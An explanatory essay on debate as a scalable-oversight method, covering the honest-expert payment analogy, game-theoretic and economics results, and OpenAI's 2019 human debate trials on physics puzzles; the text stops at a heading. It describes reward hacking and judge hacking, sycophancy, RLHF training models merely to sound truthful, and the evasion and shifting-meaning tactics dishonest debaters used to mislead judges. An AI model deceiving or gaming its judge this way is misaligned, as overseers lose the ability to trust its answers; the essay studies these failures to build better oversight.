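# Debate as a way to reward honest experts, and whether it carries over to training AI models

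## Paying an expert you cannot check, and rewarding a model you cannot check

Debate is a method proposed in AI safety research for training models on questions whose answers the trainers cannot check. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the model that the judge believes. Researchers have studied the idea since 2018. Some of the early work used people instead of models as the two experts, on the theory that a contest that keeps human experts honest might do the same for trained models.

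A team at OpenAI that ran such contests in 2019 later explained the theory with the example of a physicist. Someone who knows no physics hires the physicist to answer questions, and pays more for answers that look better. The physicist may care about the truth for other reasons, but has no financial reason to. Spending an hour checking a derivation earns no more than sounding confident, and when the right answer sounds odd to a layperson, a wrong answer that sounds natural earns more. We should expect a physicist paid this way to give lazy answers, and some false ones.

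Developers of AI models are often in the layperson's position. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to finish training a language model, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. This has made models much more useful. But if a model knew more physics than any of its raters, they could no more check its answers than the client can check the physicist's. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) says that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. The paper points to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, as an early symptom.

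### The transfer claim

The transfer claim consists of two conditional claims that the OpenAI team drew from this likeness. If non-experts can find a payment rule that reliably gets helpful answers out of human experts, a similar rule can train models on tasks that no human can evaluate directly. If no rule makes human experts behave helpfully, training models with superhuman expertise on open-ended tasks will probably also be hard.

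Neither conditional follows from the other. If a rule kept people honest but failed in training, that would refute only the hopeful conditional. If people learned to cheat a rule but models trained under it stayed honest, that would refute only the gloomy one. The team also hedged both, saying that failure with people would only suggest trouble with models, and that success with people might still leave one unsure about debaters who argue better than any human.

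Debate is a little older than the claim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI agents. Both see a question and state an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of all this, and many other considerations never come up, but the judge can follow the one line of argument that the agents chose to dispute. If both agents play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about how the others would have ended.

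Irving and colleagues based the proposal on what they called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A theorem about idealised judges encouraged them, but they regarded the claim as an empirical one that might hold for some questions and judges but not others. The models of the time were not capable enough for a test in ordinary language. So researchers at OpenAI proposed, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), to run debates with two human debaters and a human judge instead. OpenAI wrote in a post of the same title that "lessons learned in the human case can be transferred to ML [machine learning]".

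Ought, a research non-profit, reached the same idea from the problem of delegation. Its *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, notes to a 2019 talk, starts with a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Doctors and former patients know more about the surgery than this person does, and one day machines will too. Suppose these experts care only about the score the person gives their answers, which is money for a human expert and a number used in training for a model. The task is then to set the scoring so that they help as much as experts who cared about the person's interests would. Ought treated this as a single problem of mechanism design (designing rules under which self-interested parties produce the result the designer wants) for both human experts and models. It set aside what is peculiar to either, such as people's mixed motives or the choice of data for a model, but granted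 that it would eventually have to make some assumptions about the experts.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, sat on Ought's board. In the second half of 2019, he tested debate rules on people at OpenAI with Elizabeth Barnes, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, as a team named "Reflection-Humans". The physicist and the two conditionals come from their account of that work.

### What takes the place of money

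In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program has the model produce many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score, called the reward signal, favors true and helpful answers only to the extent that it reflects truth and helpfulness. If it comes from a judge who makes systematic mistakes, training pushes the model toward whatever triggers those mistakes, much as payment can push the physicist toward a confident tone. The reward can then climb while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are a judge's.

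Training by debate normally uses self-play, in which one model plays both sides, as the strongest Go and chess programs have done. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticises the solution. A weaker model judges by voting eight times. If six votes go to Alice, her turn earns a reward of 0.75 and Bob's earns 0.25, before penalties for excess length and the like. These rewards always add up to 1, so each side gains only what the other loses, as when two experts compete for one fee.

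### The arithmetic of honesty, with invented numbers

A client offers an expert $100 for an answer that convinces her, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the true answer convinces 60% of such clients and a slick wrong one convinces 70%. The expert can expect $60 from telling the truth and $70 from lying. The advantage of lying is even greater if the truth takes longer to work out.

Now the client hires two experts, lets them argue, and gives the $100 to the one she believes. The lie that did so well on its own now faces an opponent who can say what is wrong with it. Suppose an honest expert beats a lying one 70% of the time. Two honest experts, who may give the same answer and compete over who supports it better, each win half the time and can expect $50. An expert who lies against an honest opponent wins 30% of the time and can expect $30. When the opponent is honest, honesty therefore earns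 $20 more than lying, so an expert does better by being honest as long as the extra effort costs the expert less than $20.

| | Paid for approval | Debate, honest opponent | Debate, lying opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $60 | $50 | $70 |
| Lie | $70 | $30 | $50 |

The last column assumes that if both experts lie, they are equally good at it. Honesty also pays $20 more than lying there, so in this example an expert does not have to guess what the opponent will do.

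The margin depends on how often honesty wins. If an honest expert beats a lying one in a share p of debates, then against an honest opponent, honesty earns $100 × (p − ½) more than lying. At 55% the difference is $5, which a few minutes of extra work would cancel out. At 50% there is no difference, and below 50% debate rewards lying, just as paying for approval does.

The reasoning does not depend on the $100 or on there being only one possible lie. Leaving effort aside, it holds whenever honest play, treated as a single strategy, beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. A debater facing an honest opponent then wins half the time by being honest and less than half the time by any kind of dishonesty, so if both are honest, neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.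 No equilibrium involves lying. If only one debater lies, the liar would do better by being honest. If both lie, at least one wins no more than half the time and would win more than half by being honest.

The team at OpenAI concluded from this that a judge only has to favour an honest debater over a dishonest one. The judge can choose arbitrarily between two liars, since that choice does not change which strategy is best.

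Play that reaches an equilibrium would stay there, but training may not reach one. Irving and colleagues listed it as a further hope that self-play would find such equilibria and remain near them. They recognized that this could fail if agents learned to be honest, forgot how to defend against dishonesty for lack of practice, and then lost to the next agent that happened to lie.

### From win rates to incentives

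Most early experiments on debate did not give debaters the choice in this example. The researcher told one debater to defend the correct answer and the other to defend a wrong one. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides in experiments because people who are free to choose might simply prefer to tell the truth, and the experiment would then not show how well lying works. They did not want assigned sides in real training, where both agents may pick the same answer and nobody has to lie. With assigned sides, a trial measures how often the truth wins. From that figure, the arithmetic above lets us infer that a debater who could choose would do better by being honest, but the inference holds only if the liars in the trial lied about as well as anyone could.

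Irving and colleagues tested debate in a very simple game, using pictures of handwritten digits and a simple image classifier as judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, one player claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. A search program played both sides. It tried all nine false digits for each picture and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. The honest player still won on 88.9% of the pictures. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. This is good evidence that honesty was the better strategy in that game, but the game involved no language, and players could choose misleading pixels but not fake them.

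Hiding the picture from the judge stood in for superior ability, since few models in 2018 could outthink a person at anything worth debating. A hidden-information task does the same with a text that only the debaters can read. In a visible-information task, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at working out the answer, which is closer to the position of a person supervising a superhuman model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with language models in every role. They did not train the debaters, and they describe the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how good a training signal the judge would give.

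Judges' accuracy in debate also needs a baseline, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time by design, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model actively tries to mislead whenever its answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still uses the term, applying it to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, partly because a debate judge always hears an argument for the right answer, while a consultancy judge hears one only half the time.

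*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) identifies a subtler problem with the comparison. With a single expert, the judge's accuracy can rise while the expert's incentive to lie stays the same. Under approval pay, the invented client is right 60% of the time when the expert tells the truth and 30% of the time when the expert lies. Her accuracy is 45% if half the experts lie and 57% if one in ten does, but in both cases her payment rule offers $10 more for the lie. The paper's extreme example is a judge who believes whatever the model says. That judge would score very well with a model that is already truthful, while exercising no oversight.

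They propose to measure the incentive as the score an expert earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score for arguing for the false one. When two equally able debaters speak simultaneously, this is equivalent to measuring the judge's accuracy, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever debater is being scored. So in debate, unlike in consultancy, if the judge is right 70% of the time, we can infer that arguing for the true answer earns a higher score.

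Even in debate, the honest side's win rate is an average over the liars who happened to take part. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that a human trial should test whether the winning strategy is honest, and that debaters picked at random may give the wrong answer because people with more practice might learn to lie successfully. To extend the invented example, suppose that one liar in twenty knows a trick that beats an honest opponent 55% of the time, while the rest still lose 70% of their debates. The honest side would win about 69% of the debates in the trial, almost the same as if the trick did not exist. But a debater who learned the trick could expect $55 against an honest opponent, compared with $50 for being honest. The paper suggests letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most, but acknowledges that a better way of lying might remain undiscovered.

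## What economics says about paying rival experts

The payment calculation for debate starts from how often an honest expert beats a lying one. If that happens often enough, experts earn more by being honest. Economists have studied why a judge who knows less than both experts would side with the honest one in the first place. Most of their models are about courts, lobbying or sales, and the answers depend heavily on what the judge can verify.

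This work may not carry over to AI. In an online discussion of Ought's experiments, a reader asked whether there wasn't already a large literature on getting experts to reveal what they know. Another person replied that economists usually assume someone can discover the truth or see how a decision turned out, if only partly or at some cost. For instance, a company can judge a manager's advice by the profits that follow. Apart from proofs of negative results, the person knew of no economic work on cases where the ground truth never appears.

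### Experts who can hide facts but not invent them

Suppose a mechanic has graded a used car from 1 to 4 and given the seller a certificate. Each grade is worth $1,000, so a grade 3 car is worth $3,000, and all four grades are equally common. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one.

If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average value, $2,500. Sellers with a grade 3 or 4 car would do better by showing the certificate. Once they do, buyers know that the other cars are all grade 1 or 2 and will pay only $1,500 for them. Now the grade 2 sellers do better by showing their certificates too. Only grade 1 sellers have nothing to gain, so buyers can take silence to mean grade 1. Economists call this unravelling.

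It needs no rival expert, but the buyer must know that the seller has a certificate, recognise a genuine one, and assume the worst when the seller does not show it. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, note that the theory requires buyers to be extremely sceptical about all undisclosed information, and that people in earlier experiments were not sceptical enough. If our buyer naively keeps paying $2,500 for a car with no certificate, the grade 1 and grade 2 sellers will stay silent and overcharge by $1,500 and $500.

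A rival dealer can protect this buyer if the rival has a copy of the same certificate and gains when the buyer pays less. The rival shows the certificate when the buyer's guess is too high, and the seller shows it when the guess is too low. The buyer then pays the right price for every grade without having to work out what silence means.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when competition between interested parties brings out the truth. A sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition, because they can assume that withheld information is unfavourable, which pushes even a single party to disclose it (an effect called unravelling). If the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate should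 meet this condition, since its rewards make the two experts' interests completely opposed.

The verification condition is harder to meet. The buyer in the example does not need to understand engines, but must be able to tell a real certificate from a fake. An expert explaining physics to a layperson usually has no such proof to show. The expert can make false statements as easily as true ones, and the layperson may not be able to tell them apart even after a rival objects.

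### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Unlike the car seller, who already has the relevant fact, an expert often has to find it, and the person paying cannot see how hard the expert looked. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that in this situation two advocates, each paid for the success of their own side, can gather more evidence than one neutral investigator.

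Suppose a town may widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. Experts can look for evidence in favour of widening and evidence in favour of narrowing. Each search costs $10 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The town makes a change if it receives evidence for only that change, and leaves the road alone if it receives evidence for both or neither. It pays experts according to its decision.

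Suppose first that the town hires one investigator to look into both changes. It has to pay the bonus when the road changes, because a bonus for leaving the road alone would reward doing nothing. An investigator who looks into only one change earns the bonus 40% of the time. Looking into both raises this only to 48%, because the two findings sometimes cancel out and the road stays as it is. The second search adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least $125 to justify $10 of effort. On average, the town would pay $60 for $20 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough, because the second search would not make a change more likely.

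Now suppose the town hires two advocates, and pays one only if it widens the road and the other only if it narrows the road. An advocate who searches wins when they find something and the other finds nothing, which happens 24% of the time, while an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about $42 is enough to make both search, and the town pays $20 on average, which equals the cost of the work.

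The investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. If they find evidence for both changes, they earn nothing by reporting all of it and $125 by reporting only the evidence for one. An advocate would be just as willing to hide evidence for the other side, but someone else is paid to find that evidence.

The town has to recognise genuine evidence, but it never has to learn whether the road was a good idea. The case for advocates also depends on the town basing payment on its decision. If it could instead pay $25 for each genuine piece of evidence, a single investigator would be willing to make both searches for the same $20 on average. A judge who can tell good arguments from bad ones reliably enough to pay for each one separately may therefore not need a contest.

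### A listener with time for two arguments

In the examples so far, the judge can take in everything the experts choose to show. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a listener who has time to hear only two of the five facts that bear on a decision. Each fact favours one of two sides, and the right decision is the one that most of the five favour. Two debaters know all five facts. They cannot lie, and they can bring up only facts that favour their own side. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts would lead the listener to the wrong decision under various rules.

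The simplest rule is to let one debater speak and to believe them if they can produce two favourable facts. This fails in 10 of the 32 cases, those where the speaker has exactly two. A better rule puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires two favourable facts from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts can always meet this requirement, while a speaker with only two usually cannot, so the rule fails in only 4 cases.

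If both debaters speak at the same time, with one fact each, the best possible rule leads to the equivalent of 5 mistakes. If the second debater replies after hearing the first, the best rule leads to only 3. That rule is odd because when the first debater cites fact 1, the second wins by citing fact 2 but loses by citing fact 3, although facts 2 and 3 carry the same weight. The listener can learn from the choice of reply because a debater who could have cited fact 2 would have done so, and citing fact 3 therefore amounts to admitting that fact 2 favours the opponent.

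People seem to judge a counterargument partly by how closely it matches the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent points out that it has got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to name only one city where it has improved: Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 chose Brussels. A nearby city is no stronger as evidence, but naming a distant one suggests that the nearby one would not have supported the student's case.

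Rules that are easy to state may work much worse than the best ones. If the second debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, the listener decides wrongly in 7 cases, more than with a single speaker under the two-group rule. Even when nobody can lie, adding an opponent does not guarantee a better decision.

| Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
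|---|---|
| One speaker, any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One speaker, two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Both debaters at once, one fact each | 5 |
| Second debater replies to the first, "same region" rule | 7 |
| Second debater replies to the first, best rule | 3 |
| First debater names three facts, second tries to disprove one | 0 |

Glazer and Rubinstein mention the last rule only in a comment, but it is the closest to debate between AI models. The first debater names three facts as favourable, and this time the claim may be false. The second debater wins by proving that one of the three is not as claimed. A first debater who has three favourable facts names them and cannot lose. One who has only two must include a false claim, and the opponent will point to it. The listener always decides correctly after verifying at most one of the five facts. The rule works because the opponent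 knows which claim is false and the listener can check that claim alone. The mathematical proofs about debate show that similarly little checking can settle much longer arguments.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures

Lawyers have long argued over whether courts should rely on rival parties. In an adversarial procedure, the parties find and present the evidence and a passive judge decides between them. In an inquisitorial one, the judge investigates. Economic theory does not settle which is better. In Shin's model, from *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither is always better. In their model, the parties know more than an investigator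 would, but the judge sees only the most favourable evidence from each side, whereas a neutral investigator averages the evidence.

Letting the parties attack each other's evidence does not always help. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models courtroom cross-examination, in which one party questions its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something. In the model, cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

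Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a laboratory in 2000. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. A referee had to decide a dispute between two people. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled which facts came out, and the referee did nothing until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a discrediting fact.

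The result depended on what Mr. Wrong's opponent, "Mr. Right", knew. If only Mr. Wrong had any information about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions. If Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. Likewise, the rival in the car example could protect the buyer only because he had a copy of the certificate. Unlike many human experts, an opponent in self-play normally has access to the same information as the liar.

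Sometimes the decisive fact never came out under either procedure. In these cases, Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that adversarial referees were more likely than inquisitorial referees to split the disputed sum equally. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of a later version of the work, the inquisitorial referees were also more accurate in these cases, contrary to Shin's theory. Similarly, when a debate judge cannot decide, the judge's votes may split evenly, and if those votes set the reward, the honest debater and the liar earn the same.

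Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, paid experts to persuade a panel of laypeople, which none of the experiments above did. Their subjects had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a mathematics problem from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and gained 50 cents for a right answer or lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two subjects at random, showed them the correct answer and had each recommend an answer to the rest. One of these experts earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentive. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew how the experts were paid but not which expert was which.

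Listeners did better than a control group that worked alone. Under the standard theory of "cheap talk", they should have ignored both experts, because the experts could make claims without penalty and nobody could verify them. The improvement came from the problems on which both experts told the truth, because listeners tended to believe two experts who agreed. It is hard to build a training method on this result, because the expert who profited from mistakes had no good reason to be truthful and, with more practice, might have stopped telling the truth.

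Boudreau and McCubbins then added a fine for lying, which often made the experts more truthful. The fines ranged from $1 to $15, and a small one could work as well as a large one. In other rounds, the experimenters checked the experts' statements, either always or half the time, and replaced false ones with the correct answer. Checking was much more effective when they also fined experts $1 or $2 for a lie they caught. But both measures require experimenters who already know the answer.

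The variant most relevant to debate used no fines or checks. Each expert had up to three turns to give reasons and respond to the other expert's, either choosing from a list of good and bad reasons or writing their own. The experts were no more truthful than before, and the listeners always received conflicting recommendations. Yet the listeners improved more than those who heard recommendations without reasons, apparently because the arguments helped them see who was right.

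These listeners could work out part of the mathematics for themselves, however, and Boudreau and McCubbins compared them with people who heard no expert, so one expert giving reasons might have helped just as much as two. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), found that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones.

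### Paying without a verdict

Proper scoring rules pay a forecaster according to what later happens, so they do not need a judge to pick a winner. Under one of them, the Brier score, an expert who reports a probability p earns 1 − (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes the chance is 70% can expect to earn 0.79 by saying so, 0.75 by saying 50% and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Honest reporting therefore earns the most on average, even when there is only one expert. A trainer can use the same formula to reward a language model, but only once someone knows the answer to the question.

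Peer prediction scores an expert's report against another expert's report instead of the outcome. Suppose two engineers separately inspect a bridge. When one sees a crack, the other sees it too 80% of the time, and when one sees no crack, the other sees one 20% of the time. The client treats a report of a crack as an 80% forecast that the other engineer will report a crack, and a report of no crack as a 20% forecast. It then pays each engineer the Brier score of that forecast. If the other engineer is honest, an engineer who has seen a crack earns 0.84 on average for reporting it and 0.48 for denying it.

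Peer prediction can reward honest experts even if the client never finds out whether the bridge is cracked. But the scheme has a serious weakness. If both engineers report a crack on every bridge without looking, each earns 0.96, more than they would earn by reporting honestly. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Two copies of one model could settle on such a policy more easily than two strangers would. They might also share a mistaken belief, and peer prediction would reward them for agreeing on it.

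Market making again uses a kind of judge, a "market maker" that states the probability that a claim is true. A "trader" then offers an argument to change that probability and is scored by the size of the change, so an argument that moves it from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3. The process repeats until the probability settles. Ideally, the market maker has by then received every argument that could change its estimate, including rebuttals of misleading ones.

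Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried this with language models without training them. They prompted one model to play both roles and stopped when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten rounds. The final answers of Qwen3 models were on average 6% to 10% more accurate than the market maker's first answer, depending on the test. GPT models gained less than 3% on average and got slightly worse on one test of moral judgement. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, did worse on four of the five tests.

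It is unclear how much of this gain came from the market. The experiment compared the model's first answer with its answer after several more rounds of thought, and reconsidering alone might have produced some of the gain. The trader and the market maker were the same model, so the experiment did not involve an expert who knew more than the judge. Gho and colleagues also assumed that the trader argued in good faith, and they acknowledge that rewarding it for moving the probability could encourage deceptive arguments.

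So the reply about Ought's experiments was too pessimistic in one respect. In the models of disclosure, advocates and argument, the judge has to recognise good evidence while the experts are still arguing, but nobody has to see how a decision turns out. The reply itself allowed for this. It said that working institutions depend on experts or clients who can be trusted to understand the field, someone trusted who can follow an expert's reasoning once it has been explained, or a way to monitor results. Debate relies on the second of these. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can follow such an explanation when one of the two experts is trying to confuse them.

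## The first trials of debate with human experts, 2019–2020

In the OpenAI team's 2019 trials, the two debaters knew the answer to a question and the judge did not. The researchers assigned one debater to be honest throughout and let the other defend a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed.

In the earliest version, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was their accuracy before reading anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might defend either answer.

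The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed through the tasks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had suggested that debate might help judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the mistakes of those below it, so a failure with hurried workers would have been weak evidence against debate. The team then found better judges and let them talk to the debaters, but even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get the right answer.

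Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that they then gave up on baselines and set a higher target, which was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team reported no success rate for any version of its rules. Barnes later said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they had done.

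In the invented $100 fee example, an honest debater who wins 90% of the time earns $40 more than a dishonest one would against the same opponent, compared with $5 more at a 55% win rate. A high target also saves time. It takes hundreds of debates to tell a 55% win rate from a coin flip, but if the honest side is supposed to win nine debates in ten, a few losses show that something is wrong. The team could then look for the cause, change the rules and try again, mostly with its own people as debaters and judges.

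### Choosing the questions

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. In these visible-information tasks, the judge could read the whole puzzle but found the concepts confusing. The team had also tried hidden-information tasks, in which the judge saw only quotations from a text, but preferred physics because a judge of superhuman models would also face unfamiliar concepts.

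Good questions were hard to find. Each needed an answer that the debaters knew, that judges often got wrong, and that no single argument could settle. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions looked fine until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found it quite reasonable, because the question left out something important.

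In one of the team's examples, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the ice cube took up below the surface.

### Debaters who would not be pinned down

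An honest debater should be able to find the weak point in a false argument and keep the judge's attention on it, but in the free-text debates they often couldn't. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or claimed not to understand them. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and in many debates both sides ended up repeating their best points.

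Dishonest debaters also did well by choosing how to approach the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer when combined like this. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this framework did worse than those who got to present their own case. The team also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage.

It therefore made the rules symmetric. Both debaters present their cases at the same time, and then each attacks the other's. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener made fewer mistakes when the second debater replied to the first, but the debaters could not lie, and the listener had decided in advance how to interpret a reply. In the physics debates, letting one person set the terms was part of the problem.

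### One disputed claim at a time

Symmetry alone does not make debaters stick to the point. Filan asked whether the judges just needed to read more carefully, but Barnes thought the problem was more basic. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot know which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The team did this with recursion, which means that each round of the debate is about one disputed claim from the round before. A round begins with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. It then goes as follows:

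1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the statement it supports, must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both read the other's argument and write objections to it, again in 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. If they concede one, it becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

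The debate ends when no challenged objections are left or when it reaches the round limit. The judge then decides who won the last round, using the earlier rounds only for context. The team had not settled who should choose the objection to pursue, so to be cautious it let the dishonest debater choose.

The judge is also told to assume that one of the debaters never lies or misleads, so a debater who is clearly lying loses, and the judge can take anything both debaters agree on as true. Looking for one lie is easier than weighing two whole cases. The assumption may be false in real training, where both debaters might lie, but the team had pointed out that verdicts between two dishonest debaters do not change which strategy is best. Barnes and colleagues also thought that a model that starts out dishonest might never learn to be honest if the judge rewards complete honesty but not small steps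 towards it.

Under the rules, the judge was to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, but the researchers doubted that this was right. For example, suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the dishonest one raises a bad objection that the honest debater would defeat 80% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, the whole debate depends on that one point, so the honest debater may do better to concede even though the objection is wrong.

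### Words that change their meaning

Recursion gave dishonest debaters a new tactic. Honest and dishonest debaters could rarely say exactly what they meant in 250 characters, so when a round covered only one piece of an argument, a dishonest debater could give a word whatever meaning suited that piece.

The team illustrated this with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. The honest debater objects, and the dispute narrows to the primes up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims five, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

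This argument relies on the ambiguity of "between". If it includes 5, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only such prime. Each part of the argument is true under one meaning, but no single meaning makes the whole argument true. The dishonest debater can say that 5 was included when the honest debater challenges the count, and that it was excluded when the honest debater challenges the addition. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a more modest one when challenged.

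The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater asks a question of up to 200 characters about something the opponent wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from the moment they wrote that statement, who does not know how the debate has gone since. The debater can put the same question to several copies, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens outside the debate, so the judge does not have to read the rest of it.

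In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows which part to attack and objects that this range contains only one prime. The judge can check this by looking at five numbers. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If different copies had given different answers, the honest debater could have shown the judge the contradiction.

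### The ice puzzle under cross-examination

The problem came up in a real debate about the floating ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside, but here "the iceberg's displacement" could mean at least two things.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ice weighs 900 grams, so it must push aside 900 cubic centimetres of water to float. At first, 750 cubic centimetres of ice and 150 of trapped air fill that space. When the air escapes and water flows into the bubble, the ice sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of it are under water. "Displacement" has risen from 750 to 900 if it refers to the ice alone, but has stayed at 900 if it refers to ice and air together. The water could spill over only if the total increased.

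A dishonest debater who has to defend the increase can therefore say they meant the ice alone, and one who has to defend the spill can say they meant the ice and the air. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but the team's own attempt used more than 200 of the 250 characters and required the judge to compare two rounds. Such explanations did not work reliably. The team expected worse trouble with less familiar concepts, since displacement is fairly easy.

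With cross-examination, the honest debater asks copies of the opponent whether the displacement includes the air. If most copies say it includes only the ice, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increased but disputes that this causes the spill. If most copies include the air, the honest debater disputes that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The copies might also refuse to answer or say that neither description fits. The team hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the replies to show that the opponent was evasive.

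Barnes had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was unworkable because an argument can branch in too many ways. Barnes told Filan that Christiano then talked to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in the theory of computation and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle a larger class of problems. On how it worked in practice, the team said only that it seemed promising in several examples.

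Cross-examination may also disturb the equilibrium that the payment argument relies on. A dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies and the opponent can't predict them, but in self-play the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but the other team can predict and beat any move they settle on, and if they choose at random, they will often fail to match. The researchers thought that this game had no equilibrium and that training might therefore be unstable.

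### Standing in for a copy of a person

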